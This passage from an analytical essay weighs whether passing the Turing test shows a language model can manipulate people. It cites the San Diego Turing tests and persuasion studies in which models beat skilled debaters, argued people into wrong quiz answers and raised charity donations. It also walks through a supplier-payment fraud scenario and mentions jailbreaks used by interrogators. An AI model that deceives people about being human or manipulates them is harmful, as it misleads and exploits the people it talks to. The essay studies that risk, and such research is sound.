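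The test that experimenters ran was also far shorter than the ideal one. They can't ask every question, so they have to infer from a sample how the AI would answer the rest. Shieber addresses this by treating the Turing test as something like an interactive proof, a method from computer science for checking a claim by putting a series of random challenges to whoever makes it. Someone making a false claim may pass one challenge by luck, but the chance of passing all of them shrinks rapidly as the number of challenges grows. Enough challenges can make the chance of error as small as anyone wants, though never zero.

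Shieber explains how this applies to a general ability by imagining a dartboard painted black except for one red region. Someone throws darts at it at random, and 75% land in the red. After four throws, this is weak evidence about the size of the region, but after a hundred it is strong evidence that red covers more than half the board. The board stands for all possible lines of questioning in a Turing test, and the red region stands for those the machine can respond to sensibly.

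For the sake of illustration, Shieber counts a machine as having a general capacity for conversation if it can respond sensibly to more than half of all possible lines of questioning. An interrogator then tries k of them, chosen at random. If the machine lacks the general capacity, the probability that it will nevertheless respond sensibly to more than three-quarters of the sample is less than

e^(−k/16).

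For k = 100 this is about 1 in 500, and for k = 1,000 it is about 1 in 10²⁷. For k = 4 it is 0.78, so by this calculation we learn very little from four successes.

Even short conversations can rule out some explanations of how a machine passes. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every turn in every possible conversation of up to an hour, and looks up what to write next. The number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. Shieber estimates that for conversations of about 140 words, which take less than a minute to speak, such a machine would need more storage than the universe could hold. If a machine can respond sensibly to a large share of the questions an interrogator might ask in five minutes, it cannot be using a complete list of prepared answers. That is a fairly strong conclusion about how the machine works, but it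 doesn't show whether the machine could manipulate people, for example by frightening them into buying something.

The five-minute experiments also had enough conversations for this kind of calculation, since GPT-4.5 played 254 games with the persona prompt. But Shieber's formula assumes that questions are a random sample of everything one can say to a person, and the interrogators mostly kept to a narrow range. They made small talk in 61% of games and asked about things like opinions, feelings and experiences in 50%, but tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. (A single game could fall into several categories.)

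Shieber describes an extreme case of the same problem. If an interrogator keeps to a topic that she knows the machine can handle, the transcript will look like a pass but will provide no information about the machine's general capacity. Nobody rigged the San Diego games this way, and interrogators who choose each question based on earlier answers can, in principle, learn more than they would from random questions. But the San Diego interrogators were trying to find out who was human, and had no reason to test whether a witness could change their minds about a vaccine or get them to lend it money. Going from five minutes to fifteen gave them more time for the same task. By Shieber's reasoning, the results are good evidence about further short conversations of the same sort, but much weaker evidence about what happens when the machine tries to influence someone.

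Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, replying to the *Nature* commentary in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, object to inferring a general ability from matching behaviour at all. Different processes can produce the same output, so a machine and a person who perform alike on a test may not perform alike elsewhere. They cite a study in which language models often gave news sources the same final reliability ratings as human evaluators did. The final ratings didn't show that when the evidence was thin or conflicting, the humans frequently became less confident or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers anyway.

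The objection is partly about what counts as intelligence, which matters less here because a machine that frightens a householder into buying an alarm has succeeded in manipulating them, however it produced its words. But the point about prediction still applies. Someone who saw a stranger chat easily and lie convincingly might reasonably guess that the stranger had other social skills, because in their experience such skills go together in people. They would need separate evidence that these skills also go together in language models.

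### The argument from substitution

1. A machine that passes can take a person's place in a typed conversation without the other party noticing.
2. Fraud and covert influence campaigns need people to hold such conversations, for example by posing as a new friend, a colleague or a fellow voter.
3. Therefore, a machine that passes can take over those roles.
4. A machine that can take over a manipulator's role can manipulate people as well as the manipulator did.
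5. Therefore, a machine that passes can manipulate people as well as a human can.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in a 2023 essay for *The Atlantic* quoted in Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI*, called AI systems that pass for real people online "counterfeit people" and considered them the most dangerous artifacts in human history. He expected them to exploit our fears and anxieties, and to talk us into policies and convictions that would leave us open to more manipulation. He wanted to outlaw both making counterfeit people and passing them along, and he wanted a watermark, like the pattern that protects many banknotes, so that phones and computers could warn users about a fake.

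Jones and Bergen adopt Dennett's phrase and describe the Turing test as fundamentally a measure of "substitutability". They conclude that models can already stand in for a person in a short conversation, and could take over parts of jobs that consist of brief exchanges. They expect the worst harms where people do not realise they are dealing with an AI. Bergen told UC San Diego that many people would like to use bots to get others to share their social security numbers, vote for a party or buy a product. The experiments did not measure how often such attempts would succeed.

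The evidence for the first premise is good for short conversations. The target of a fraud usually has no real person in a second window to compare the model with, and may not suspect a machine at all. A model that wins three-party games should therefore have little trouble passing for human with an unsuspecting stranger. It is unclear whether it could keep this up for the weeks or months that some frauds take, since no game in San Diego lasted longer than fifteen minutes.

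The argument breaks down at the claim that whatever can take over a role can perform it equally well. A manipulator has to gain access to a target and then has to succeed with that target. The overall rate of success is the product of the two:

P(success) = P(access) × P(success given access).

Suppose a swindler and a machine each message 100 people, and 40 people in each group reply and accept the sender as a real person. The swindler gets money from 10 of his 40, and the machine from 2 of its 40. A Turing test could show that the two are equally believable as people, but it would not measure the fivefold difference in how many people give them money.

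The two stages also affect each other. A request for money may itself make a target wonder who is writing, so a machine that seemed human while chatting could lose that advantage when it asked for something. The interrogators in San Diego never faced such a request. Experiments on fraud and covert online accounts do test the later stage, so they are better evidence about it than any win rate.

Dennett's warning could be correct even if the machine is a worse swindler than the human. He stressed that counterfeit people, unlike nuclear bombs, can reproduce. If the machine in the example could write to a hundred times as many people as the swindler, it would find twenty times as many victims despite succeeding less often. Jones and Bergen also describe a harm that requires no manipulation. Simulated company might lead people to value real company less, just as counterfeit money debases a currency.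 Both are serious reasons to care about machines that pass as human, but neither requires a machine to manipulate people as well as a human can.

### Level, link and kind

We need evidence from outside the Turing test to tell whether the conclusion is nevertheless true. For example, the San Diego results don't show how models compare with people who are trying to change someone's mind, especially those who do it for a living.

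How much passing matters depends on whether a model needs to seem human to influence people. If its influence disappears once people know what it is, passing matters a great deal, though it might still not be enough. But a model that sways people just as easily when they know could fail every Turing test and still be a capable manipulator.

The remaining question is what kind of influence the models have. Even if an experiment finds that a conversation with a model changes people's opinions as much as a conversation with a person does, the model might have used rational persuasion, as the salesman does when he points out the flimsy lock. The result would then not be evidence of manipulation.

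## The case that the test measures only how human a machine seems

On a more modest reading, a win in the Turing test shows only how well the machine's messages matched one interrogator's idea of a person. The arguments from deception, generality and substitution all treat a win as a sign of some wider ability. Marcus calls the test a measure of human gullibility. Jones and Bergen think more highly of it, but they also suggest that it measures "humanlikeness" rather than intelligence, and only indirectly.

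### What interrogators go by

An interrogator can only compare the messages from each witness with her ideas of how people and AIs write. According to Jones and Bergen, a witness does well by matching her idea of a person or by differing from her idea of an AI, and either idea may be wrong.

ELIZA's results show how much interrogators' expectations of an AI can matter. Many of those who picked ELIZA as the human thought it was too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. Its wins therefore can't be fully explained by the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to see human qualities in a simple program, which got its name from people's reactions to this chatbot. Jones and Bergen do accept that some interrogators may have been gullible or inattentive.

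These interrogators had presumably used ChatGPT or something like it, and expected a machine to be polite and helpful. Rudeness could not have helped ELIZA in this way in 1966, when nobody had used a polite chatbot. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test's results may change quickly as people's expectations of machines change. The results can change even if the machine stays the same.

Interrogators mostly relied on small talk and personal questions, not the chess and arithmetic that Turing imagined. In 13% of the five-minute games, they checked whether the witness was aware of its situation, such as the weather or the layout of the game's screen. The reasons they gave for their verdicts were also more about manner than knowledge. Linguistic style, such as a typo, made up 27% of the reasons, and the flow of the conversation, such as repeatedly avoiding questions, made up 23%. Many interrogators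 reported only a gut feeling.

Interrogators were most accurate when they typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions, but few did either. Jones and Bergen can't tell whether these methods work or whether good interrogators happened to choose them. Questions about the weather and about human experiences were among the least effective. Language models learn from many descriptions of falling in love or feeling the wind on one's face, so they can probably produce another easily.

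Interrogators were most accurate when they judged witnesses by how directly they handled questions or by what they didn't know. Some correctly identified the person because that witness didn't know something any AI would know. A machine now has to hide much of its knowledge to pass.

### How a machine can seem more human than people do

If verdicts measure how well a witness fits the interrogator's expectations, it makes sense that GPT-4.5 could beat real people in 73% of its games. A casting director may likewise choose an actor over a real detective to play a detective because the actor looks more like one.

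A simple model makes this more precise. Suppose each witness gets a score for how human it seems to the interrogator, who picks the witness with the higher score. The scores of human witnesses vary around their average with a standard deviation of σ. The machine's scores vary just as much, but their average is higher by d. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, the machine's win rate is

Φ(d / (σ√2)),

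where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A win rate of 73% requires d to be about 0.87σ. The machine's average score would then be higher than the scores of about four people in five. It could get there without writing much like a real person, as long as it differed from real people in ways that interrogators did not notice or did not associate with machines.

*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, by Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, provides some evidence of such differences. They collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI models on six tasks, and ran 72,191 "Turing-like" tests with 1,916 human judges and 10 AI judges. In most of these tests, the judge saw a single finished answer or conversation and had to say whether it came from a human or a machine. When people read conversations between two humans, they judged the speakers to be human 64% of the time. In conversations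 between machines, they judged Blenderbot, an older chatbot from Meta, to be human 67% of the time.

That difference is small, but Blenderbot was the hardest chatbot for people to recognise and the easiest for a simple classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort things into groups. The classifier processed only single sentences, while people could read whole conversations. Blenderbot's sentences must therefore have differed from human ones in some regular way that didn't make them seem mechanical to people.

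AI judges can have misleading expectations too. According to Inc. Russia, researchers at Université Paris Cité had seven chatbots, including ChatGPT 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, interrogate hidden players, who were 20 volunteers and the same seven models. The interrogators could ask up to ten questions and knew the players might lie, but they identified a machine in only 3 of 98 games. On average, they judged machines to be human more often than they did the volunteers.

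The three machines they caught had only a short instruction to act human, and their overly neat answers gave them away. They caught no machine that had been given a detailed persona, that of a 21-year-old runner who likes playing jazz trumpet and may make typos. This persona also shortened the models' answers to an average of 39 words, compared with 38 for the volunteers. Claude Opus 4.6 later did much better at identifying the machines in the San Diego transcripts, though it had the advantage of comparing a human and a machine side by side.

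### Older objections

Philosophers and computer scientists criticised the Turing test long before language models could pass it. They argued that passing it does not show that a machine is intelligent, and some of their objections are weaker against the claim that passing shows an ability to manipulate people.

Pat Hayes and Kenneth Ford argued in 1995 that passing the test was not a sensible goal for AI. Jones and Bergen cite them for the complaint that people are poor judges of intelligence because they so readily see human qualities in simple systems. This is a serious fault in a test of intelligence but less of one in a test of manipulation, since a manipulator's targets are fallible too. If Marcus is right that the Turing test measures gullibility, that makes it more relevant to manipulation, although it measures only gullibility about whether the other party is human.

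Block's *Psychologism and Behaviorism* discusses the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave exactly alike in every actual and possible situation while only one of them was intelligent. Block's machine that looks up stored replies is meant to be an example of the unintelligent kind. This objection has little force against the inference from passing the test to being able to manipulate people, since frightening words have the same effect on a householder whatever process produces them.

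Robert French, a cognitive scientist, thought the test too hard in ways that have little to do with intelligence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites his charge that the test is chauvinistic because it recognises intelligence only in things that can hold a conversation with us. Jones and Bergen cite his complaint that the machine has to deceive while the person can be honest. The encyclopedia answers the charge of chauvinism by saying that Turing claimed only that a machine's ability to converse as we do gives us good grounds for thinking it has our kind of intelligence, not that a machine must pass to be intelligent. Likewise, failing the test would not show that a machine is a poor manipulator, because a chatbot that admits to being an AI loses at once, however good it may be at frightening or flattering people.

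Another objection is that people who know what a test involves can build or train a machine so narrowly for it that passing no longer shows much. A learner who has spent months driving only the examiner's usual route may pass without being able to drive anywhere else. For example, a 2012 analysis that Marcus quotes described how the chatbot Eugene Goostman masked its limitations with "ploys" such as changing the subject, asking questions and using humour. Pantsar (2025), in *Intelligence is not deception*, adds that the chatbot hid its failings by posing as a young boy who wasn't a native speaker. He also notes that Turing warned against training machines specifically for the test.

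The objection applies to the combination of GPT-4.5 and its prompt, because Jones and Bergen chose that combination for how human it seemed. If they had looked for the combination that was best at selling burglar alarms, they might have chosen a different one. The objection doesn't apply in the same way to GPT-4.5 itself, which OpenAI built for general use.

Pantsar mainly argues against treating deception as the mark of intelligence. Impersonating humans is only one type of activity, and a machine might do it without intelligence, or be intelligent in other ways and do it badly. He points out that many birds deceive predators by acting injured, which biologists usually regard as instinct. Deception matters more to the question of manipulation, since it is one way of manipulating people. But the bird example also shows how narrow an ability to deceive can be, because a bird can mislead a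 fox about its wing without being able to mislead it about anything else. Language models are more versatile, but the Turing test checks only whether they can deceive people about being human.

### Imitating people and being good at a task

If seeming human and being good at a task are different, some machines should be better at one than the other. Zhang and colleagues report that the ability to imitate people had "minimal correlation" with the usual measures of AI performance. They tested nine models on a single task, writing captions for images. Their performance measures, BLEU and CIDEr, score a caption by how closely its wording matches captions written by people. A model called GIT scored higher than one called BLIP, but BLIP was better at imitating people. Judges recognised only 37% of BLIP's captions as a machine's work. Other pairs of models were about equally good at imitation but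 had different caption scores.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a picture of a dog that people mistake for a wolf because it is so hard to see. A machine that also calls it a wolf is wrong but imitates people well. By the same reasoning, a machine that correctly calls it a dog imitates them badly.

This supports the view that a model's ability can differ from how human it seems. It doesn't show that the two are unrelated in general, because nine captioning models are a small sample and captions are very different from conversations. The study also didn't measure persuasion, so it doesn't show whether better imitators are better or worse at changing people's minds.

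Zhang and colleagues also ran a live test through a phone app, in which a judge questioned a person and a machine. The judges identified GPT-3.5 Turbo correctly every time, even though people who only read finished conversations had often mistaken AI models for humans. The researchers suggest that the model may have given itself away by refusing to answer certain questions. When they used Meta's Llama 3 70B with its safeguards turned off, the judges began to make mistakes. The two models differ in other ways too, but a model that habitually says "I am an AI" can fail a Turing test regardless of its other abilities.

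In another version of the live test, the researchers asked the human players to imitate a machine. Judges still told the person from the machine every time. These people presumably had ordinary social skills and could mislead others about many things, so anyone who judged their general ability to deceive by this imitation would have badly underestimated it.

### Whether tricks can beat a real person

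Jones and Bergen answer the charge that the models won by superficial tricks, such as using slang that nobody expects from an AI. They argue that a machine might fail for superficial reasons, but that such tricks alone are not enough to beat a real person about half the time, as a three-party test requires.

ELIZA's results count against the claim that the models had nothing but tricks, because ELIZA had little else and lost more than three-quarters of its games. To pass, a model also has to make sense, remember what it has said and give a believable account of its day, which the first chatbots could not do for long.

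A real opponent sets a minimum standard of conversation, but tricks of style can still decide the outcome once a machine meets it. If the person and the machine both give sensible answers about their weekend, the interrogator must look for another difference, and the machine may win because its style is closer to what she expects. The persona prompt doubled GPT-4.5's win rate, which suggests that this happened. In terms of the bell curves above, the prompt raised the model's average score by about 1.4 standard deviations, from somewhat below the human average to well above it.

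A better reply for someone who thinks the test does reveal an ability to manipulate is that interrogators mostly tested social and emotional qualities, which are surely closer to a manipulator's skills than chess or arithmetic. In The Week's *AI has passed the Turing test*, Jones says that advanced models can match people's tone, directness, humour and fallibility. Most of these would help a con artist, and a machine with none of them would probably be bad at conning people.

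That is a reason to expect some connection, but it doesn't show how strong the connection is. A joke may convince an interrogator that a witness is human without making the interrogator like or trust it more. Some behaviour that wins games may even be a disadvantage elsewhere. The Week reports that the persona prompts worked partly by leading the models to make human mistakes. The kind of typo that helps a witness seem human won't help a fraudster posing as a bank.

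### What a manipulator needs besides seeming human

Suppose a fraudster wants an accounts clerk to send a £10,000 payment to the wrong bank account. It helps if the clerk takes the fraudster for a real person at a real supplier, but the fraud also requires several things that a Turing test doesn't measure.

The fraudster has to get the clerk to pay as well as believe him. He also has to lead the conversation. In San Diego, the interrogator usually chose what to talk about, so a witness could do well just by answering. The clerk has no reason to bring up a new bank account, so the fraudster must raise the subject and keep the conversation on it without making her suspicious.

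He also has to choose an approach. He could pose as the supplier or as the clerk's own manager, and he could be friendly or impatient. In San Diego, the researchers made the equivalent choice for the models when they wrote the persona prompt. Models may be worse at this part, as Bergen remarked, although the model in the Finnish experiment did suggest a suitable persona when the researchers asked for one. Deciding how to approach a particular clerk is a different task, and a test cannot measure that ability if the prompt supplies the approach.

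Knowing what the clerk believes, wants and fears would help him. If she is new and worried about paying suppliers late, a reminder that the bill is overdue may persuade her, while an experienced clerk would just check the records. The models in San Diego didn't need to adapt to each interrogator like this. The same young introverted character beat the human witnesses with students and with online workers, who were on average almost twice the students' age. Models may be able to form a detailed picture of the person they are talking to, but they can win without one by playing a character who fits most people's idea of a human.

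The fraud may also take days. The fraudster might ask a harmless question on Monday, thank the clerk warmly on Wednesday and mention the new account on Friday. He has to remember what he has told her, wait for the right moment and change the plan if she becomes suspicious. The games in San Diego were too short to test any of this. In Zhang and colleagues' live test with Llama, which had up to eight exchanges, judges got better at detecting the machine as conversations grew longer. We can't infer from that what would happen over a week, when the target might not be looking for a machine.

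Pantsar proposes a test that would come closer to this situation. Experimenters would introduce an AI into a community whose members interact regularly, such as a group of mathematicians, without telling them that it was a machine. After many interactions, the experimenters would ask the members whether they had recognised it as a machine. Pantsar intends this as a test of intelligence and wants to use systems that were not developed to impersonate people. The test could show whether a machine can go unnoticed for a long time, but not whether it could get the members to do anything they would otherwise refuse.

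Finally, the fraudster has to succeed when the clerk has something to lose. A wrong verdict cost the interrogators in San Diego nothing, so it made sense for them to choose whichever witness seemed even slightly more human. Let p be the clerk's confidence that the request is genuine. If she pays and it is false, her company loses £10,000. If she refuses and it is genuine, the company has to pay, say, a £200 late fee. Paying is the better choice only if

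p × 200 > (1 − p) × 10,000,

which means that she should be more than 98% confident. A machine that left every interrogator 60% confident that it was the human would win all its games, but a careful clerk who was only 60% confident would not pay. Real people seldom do this calculation, and fraudsters often hurry them so that they don't think about the possible loss. The interrogators in San Diego had a time limit too, but no witness had any reason to rush them into a costly decision.

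## How models compare with skilled human persuaders

Manipulating people involves changing what they do, which a Turing test doesn't measure. Persuasion experiments come closer. Researchers usually ask people how far they agree with a claim, let them talk to a person or a model that argues for it, and then ask them again. Whoever moves people's answers further toward the claim is the better persuader, at least on that claim and with those people. The result also depends on which humans the model competes against. The first experiments used ordinary writers, and later ones have used paid persuaders, champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

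### Ordinary people and campaign adverts

Early comparisons mostly used a single written message. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, reports that arguments by Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus were about as persuasive as those written by people, and that GPT-4's political messages did about as well as those of professional consultants.

Models are more persuasive in a conversation, where they can answer objections, than in a single message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and others found that GPT-4o moved British adults' opinions 41% further in a conversation than with a single message. For GPT-4.5 the gain was 52%. In conversation, GPT-4o moved opinions by about 10.1 points on a 100-point scale and GPT-4.5 by about 10.5. The two effects were almost the same, although GPT-4.5 had seemed more human than GPT-4o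 in the San Diego study when neither had a persona prompt. Two models are too few to show a pattern.

GPT-4 also did well in live debates. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* found that when GPT-4 was given some personal details about its listener, it was more persuasive than a human opponent in 64% of the pairings that had a winner. But the people in such experiments often had little to gain by trying hard, so Schoenegger, Lee and colleagues (2025) paid their human persuaders for results in *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*. They have since added a second experiment, changed the order of authors and given the paper a more cautious title, *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025).

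The first experiment had 1,242 participants from Prolific. Of these, 354 were persuaders and 888 took a quiz of ten questions, each with two answers to choose from. Some took the quiz alone, some chatted with a human persuader about each question, and some chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The software decided at random whether the persuader should argue for the right answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answers the persuaders had argued for. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

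Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the human persuaders. Most of the difference came from questions on which the persuader argued for a wrong answer. Quiz takers working alone got about 70% of questions right. Accuracy fell to 62% when humans argued for the wrong answers and to 55% when Claude did, so Claude lowered it by about twice as much.

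The second experiment used DeepSeek v3, whose overall lead over the same human persuaders could be due to chance (62.6% against 59.3%), though it was better than they were at misleading people. Claude's lead shrank during the quiz, from about 13 points on the first question by about a point with each further question, which would leave about 4 points by the tenth. The human persuaders did not become less persuasive over time. Liu and colleagues found that quiz takers who had seen through one of Claude's wrong answers followed its advice less often afterwards, while seeing through a human's made no clear difference.

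*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) shows that whether a model's advantage wears off as people get to know it depends on whether they learn when they have been misled. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, who ran the San Diego Turing tests, co-wrote the paper. In one experiment, people discussed five reasoning questions with either GPT-5 or an untrained human adviser, and learned the correct answer after each conversation. They chose the answer their adviser argued for 83% of the time with GPT-5 and 65% of the time with a human. GPT-5 became much more persuasive if its earlier advice had always been right, whereas a good record hardly helped the human advisers.

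In another experiment, some participants never learned the correct answers. After four conversations, an assistant that had been wrong every time was at least as persuasive as one that had been right every time. In 48% of cases, it talked people out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. People outside experiments often get no feedback either, so the decline that Liu and colleagues saw may be the exception.

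A third kind of comparison is with the adverts that political campaigns already use, which professionals presumably make. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (2025) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in conversations with Americans about immigration, transgender rights and the minimum wage, was no more persuasive than a campaign video of 30 to 60 seconds. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. On whether illegal immigrants should pay the lower in-state college fees, a chat with one of four models raised support by 20 percentage points, while a video raised it by 13.5.

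The models had clearly improved, but the chatbot typically wrote about 600 words, while a one-minute advert has room for perhaps 150. A campaign worker with as much time as the chatbot might have been as persuasive.

### The contest with experts

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, gave that time to people chosen for their skill at persuading. The team works mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK government's AI Security Institute. Between October 2025 and May 2026, they ran four preregistered experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion.

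In the first three experiments, each of these people rated their agreement with a stance on UK policy from 0 to 100. Software then matched them at random with a person or an AI model, which argued for the stance in typed messages. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, instructed to rely on giving information. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. Conversations lasted two to ten rounds and typically took 14 minutes, and participants then rated the stance again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

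The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved people, in points beyond the control group, and how many points further the AI models moved them.

| Human persuaders | Pay | Preparation | Effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 laypeople selected by tournament | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation | 4 days' notice, 3 hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
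| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour | 7 days' notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation | 21 days' notice, 8 hours' paid research, 1.5 hours' practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation | About 6 weeks' notice, 16 hours' paid preparation, 7 hours' practice | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Everyone except the random laypeople also competed for four prizes of £250 to £1,000. Payment per conversation depended on how well a persuader did compared with the AI.

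The random laypeople were Prolific workers, who were offered the same terms as the workers in Liu and colleagues' study. To find better persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues held a four-round tournament among 1,154 workers and invited roughly the best tenth to take part. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which stances they would find easiest to argue, and every other group used those stances too. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm, and the typical one had held about 10,000 conversations for various causes.

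Coaching was meant to help the debaters learn from the AI that had beaten them. Over two four-hour sessions, they could chat with it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved people, and check what the AI would have written in their place at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made about 50% more claims. But their persuasive effect rose by only about 1 point, with a 95% interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the coaching may have done nothing.

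The last two rows of the table make the coaching look even less useful than it was. The AI's 4.6-point lead over the uncoached debaters is calculated from its average over three experiments. In the experiment where the debaters first competed, the AI led them by 6.0 points, which is the figure to compare with its 4.1-point lead after coaching.

As an example of what the points mean, suppose people who had the non-political chat give a stance an average of 45 out of 100. A similar group that talked with elite debaters would give it

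45 + 8.3 = 53.3,

and a group that talked with an AI would give it

45 + 8.3 + 4.6 = 57.9.

The AI's effect is the full 12.9-point difference from 45, about one and a half times the debaters' effect. The control group matters because people may give a slightly different rating the second time even if nobody has argued with them.

Individual shifts can vary widely around the average of 12.9 points. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 argued with people who reported their belief after each of its messages. About half barely changed their belief, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partly back. The British participants probably varied in the same way, since many of them changed sides. Of those who opposed a stance at the start, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with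 24% to 34% after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group of persuaders.

Hackenburg and colleagues also checked whether the group averages hid a few exceptional persuaders, and found no sign of any. They made 318 estimates of individual persuaders' effects in the first two experiments, counting the coached debaters twice. The highest was 9.9 points, 4 points below the AI's average in those experiments. They had adjusted each estimate towards the average of the person's group, because a debater with about twenty conversations may just have been lucky. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were far enough above the AI's to look meaningful. Luck alone would produce about sixteen if the persuaders were really equal to the AI. This is good evidence that people who can beat the AI are rare in these groups, but weaker evidence that there are none, because twenty conversations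 are too few to judge one person's ability reliably.

The evidence is fairly clear that, in typed conversations about policy between strangers, the models were much more persuasive than ordinary people and, by a smaller margin, more persuasive than some of the world's best debaters. The main reason for caution is that the evidence about experts comes largely from one group of researchers, as Hackenburg also led the earlier comparison with political consultants.

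### Length and speed

The debaters wrote about 54 words per reply and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and replied in under a second. Hackenburg and colleagues use "throughput" to mean the rate at which a persuader produces written content. To test whether higher throughput explained the AI's lead, they removed that advantage.

They made some of the models in the second experiment write like debaters. Slowing the models down was simple, because the software could hold back each reply for a time drawn at random around an average of 92 seconds. Controlling the length was harder, since models that are told to write about 50 words often write more or fewer. The researchers therefore gave each model a new target every day, which made up for its earlier errors. If E is the length they wanted on average, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of the planned conversations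 already finished, the next target is

(E − pM) / (1 − p).

For example, suppose the aim is an average of 51 words, and halfway through the experiment a model has averaged 61. Its next target is (51 − 0.5 × 61) / 0.5 = 41 words. If it averages 41 words from then on, its overall average will be 51. In practice, the constrained models averaged 55 words, close to the coached debaters' 59.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with a 95% interval from −1.7 to +1.6, while the unconstrained models were still about 4 points ahead of both. (The constraint also made the AI seem more human to the people it talked to, so here it persuaded less when it seemed more human.)

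The constrained models still wrote slightly more than the debaters. Their conversations averaged 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, which works out to roughly 350 words per conversation for the models and 280 for the debaters. If anything, then, the tie slightly overstates the AI's skill relative to the debaters'. The unconstrained models wrote about 1,900 words per conversation.

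Hackenburg and colleagues think that longer messages are more persuasive because they contain more claims. The unconstrained models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained ones about 12. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, the difference between AI and human persuaders was no longer significant.

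However, the number of claims can't be the whole explanation. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to a debater's conversation, an increase of 54%, so the coached debaters must have made fewer than five. The constrained models made more than twice as many and did no better. Each of the debaters' claims must have been more persuasive, or the debaters made up for the difference in some other way. The experiment also changed length and speed together, so we don't know how much each contributed. A reader who gets 300 words at once may have less opportunity to think of objections.

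Liu and colleagues had a different explanation for Claude's success. They found that it used words like "completely" and "totally" more than people did, and that persuaders who used such words more often succeeded more often. But Claude also wrote about 70 words per question, compared with 14 for the humans. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, the AI used fewer of these emphatic words than the human persuaders and was still more persuasive. Confident wording may help in a quiz, where the listener mainly wants to know whether to trust the answer, but an AI doesn't seem to need it to be more persuasive than people.

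At the same pace, the AI only ties with the debaters, so its advantage without that limit may come partly from being able to say more, rather than from greater skill. But even the tie is with coached international debaters, a standard that very few people could meet. And whoever uses a model to persuade people has no reason to slow it down, so the unconstrained result is the better guide to what would happen.

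### Asking for money

In the fourth experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues, participants decided whether to give up real money, rather than just change a rating on a screen. Each participant got a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. That is much less than the £10,000 of company money that the clerk in the earlier example could have lost.

The researchers chose Save the Children to suit the human persuaders, who were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers again earned £140 an hour and competed for prizes. The researchers compared them with Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve. The experiment had 2,888 participants, including a control group.

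People who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and people who had talked to Claude gave 21.3 pence more, over three times the canvassers' effect. There is little doubt that Claude did better, since the 95% interval for the 14.7 pence difference between them runs from 11.3 to 18.1 pence. The ratio is quite uncertain, because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. If the true difference is 14.7 pence, Claude's effect was between about two and eleven times theirs.

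Claude did slightly better than the canvassers at getting people to donate, by 6 percentage points, and much better at getting donors to give more, by nearly 13 pence. Participants also rated Claude as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, so it seems to have offered more than facts.

This experiment comes closest to the swindler's second stage, in which a target who is already talking has to hand over money. But the participants were giving a well-known charity money they had only just received, and £1 is too little for most people to worry about, so the result doesn't show that Claude would be three times as good as a swindler at getting someone's savings. None of the experiments shows whether the AI's lead would hold with thousands of pounds at stake.

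### How long the effects last

Several other experiments suggest that a chatbot's persuasive effects last beyond the next day, which matters much more for an election than for a donation. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), a chatbot's influence on the moral judgements of about fifty people was still present two weeks later. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025), an AI tutor was initially better than a textbook at correcting false beliefs. It had lost much of that advantage by two months, though both still worked better than using neither.

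In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their participants again. In the experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people rated the same stances five to ten months after their conversation, and most of the conversation's effect had disappeared.

| Persuader | Effect just after the conversation | Effect 5 to 10 months later |
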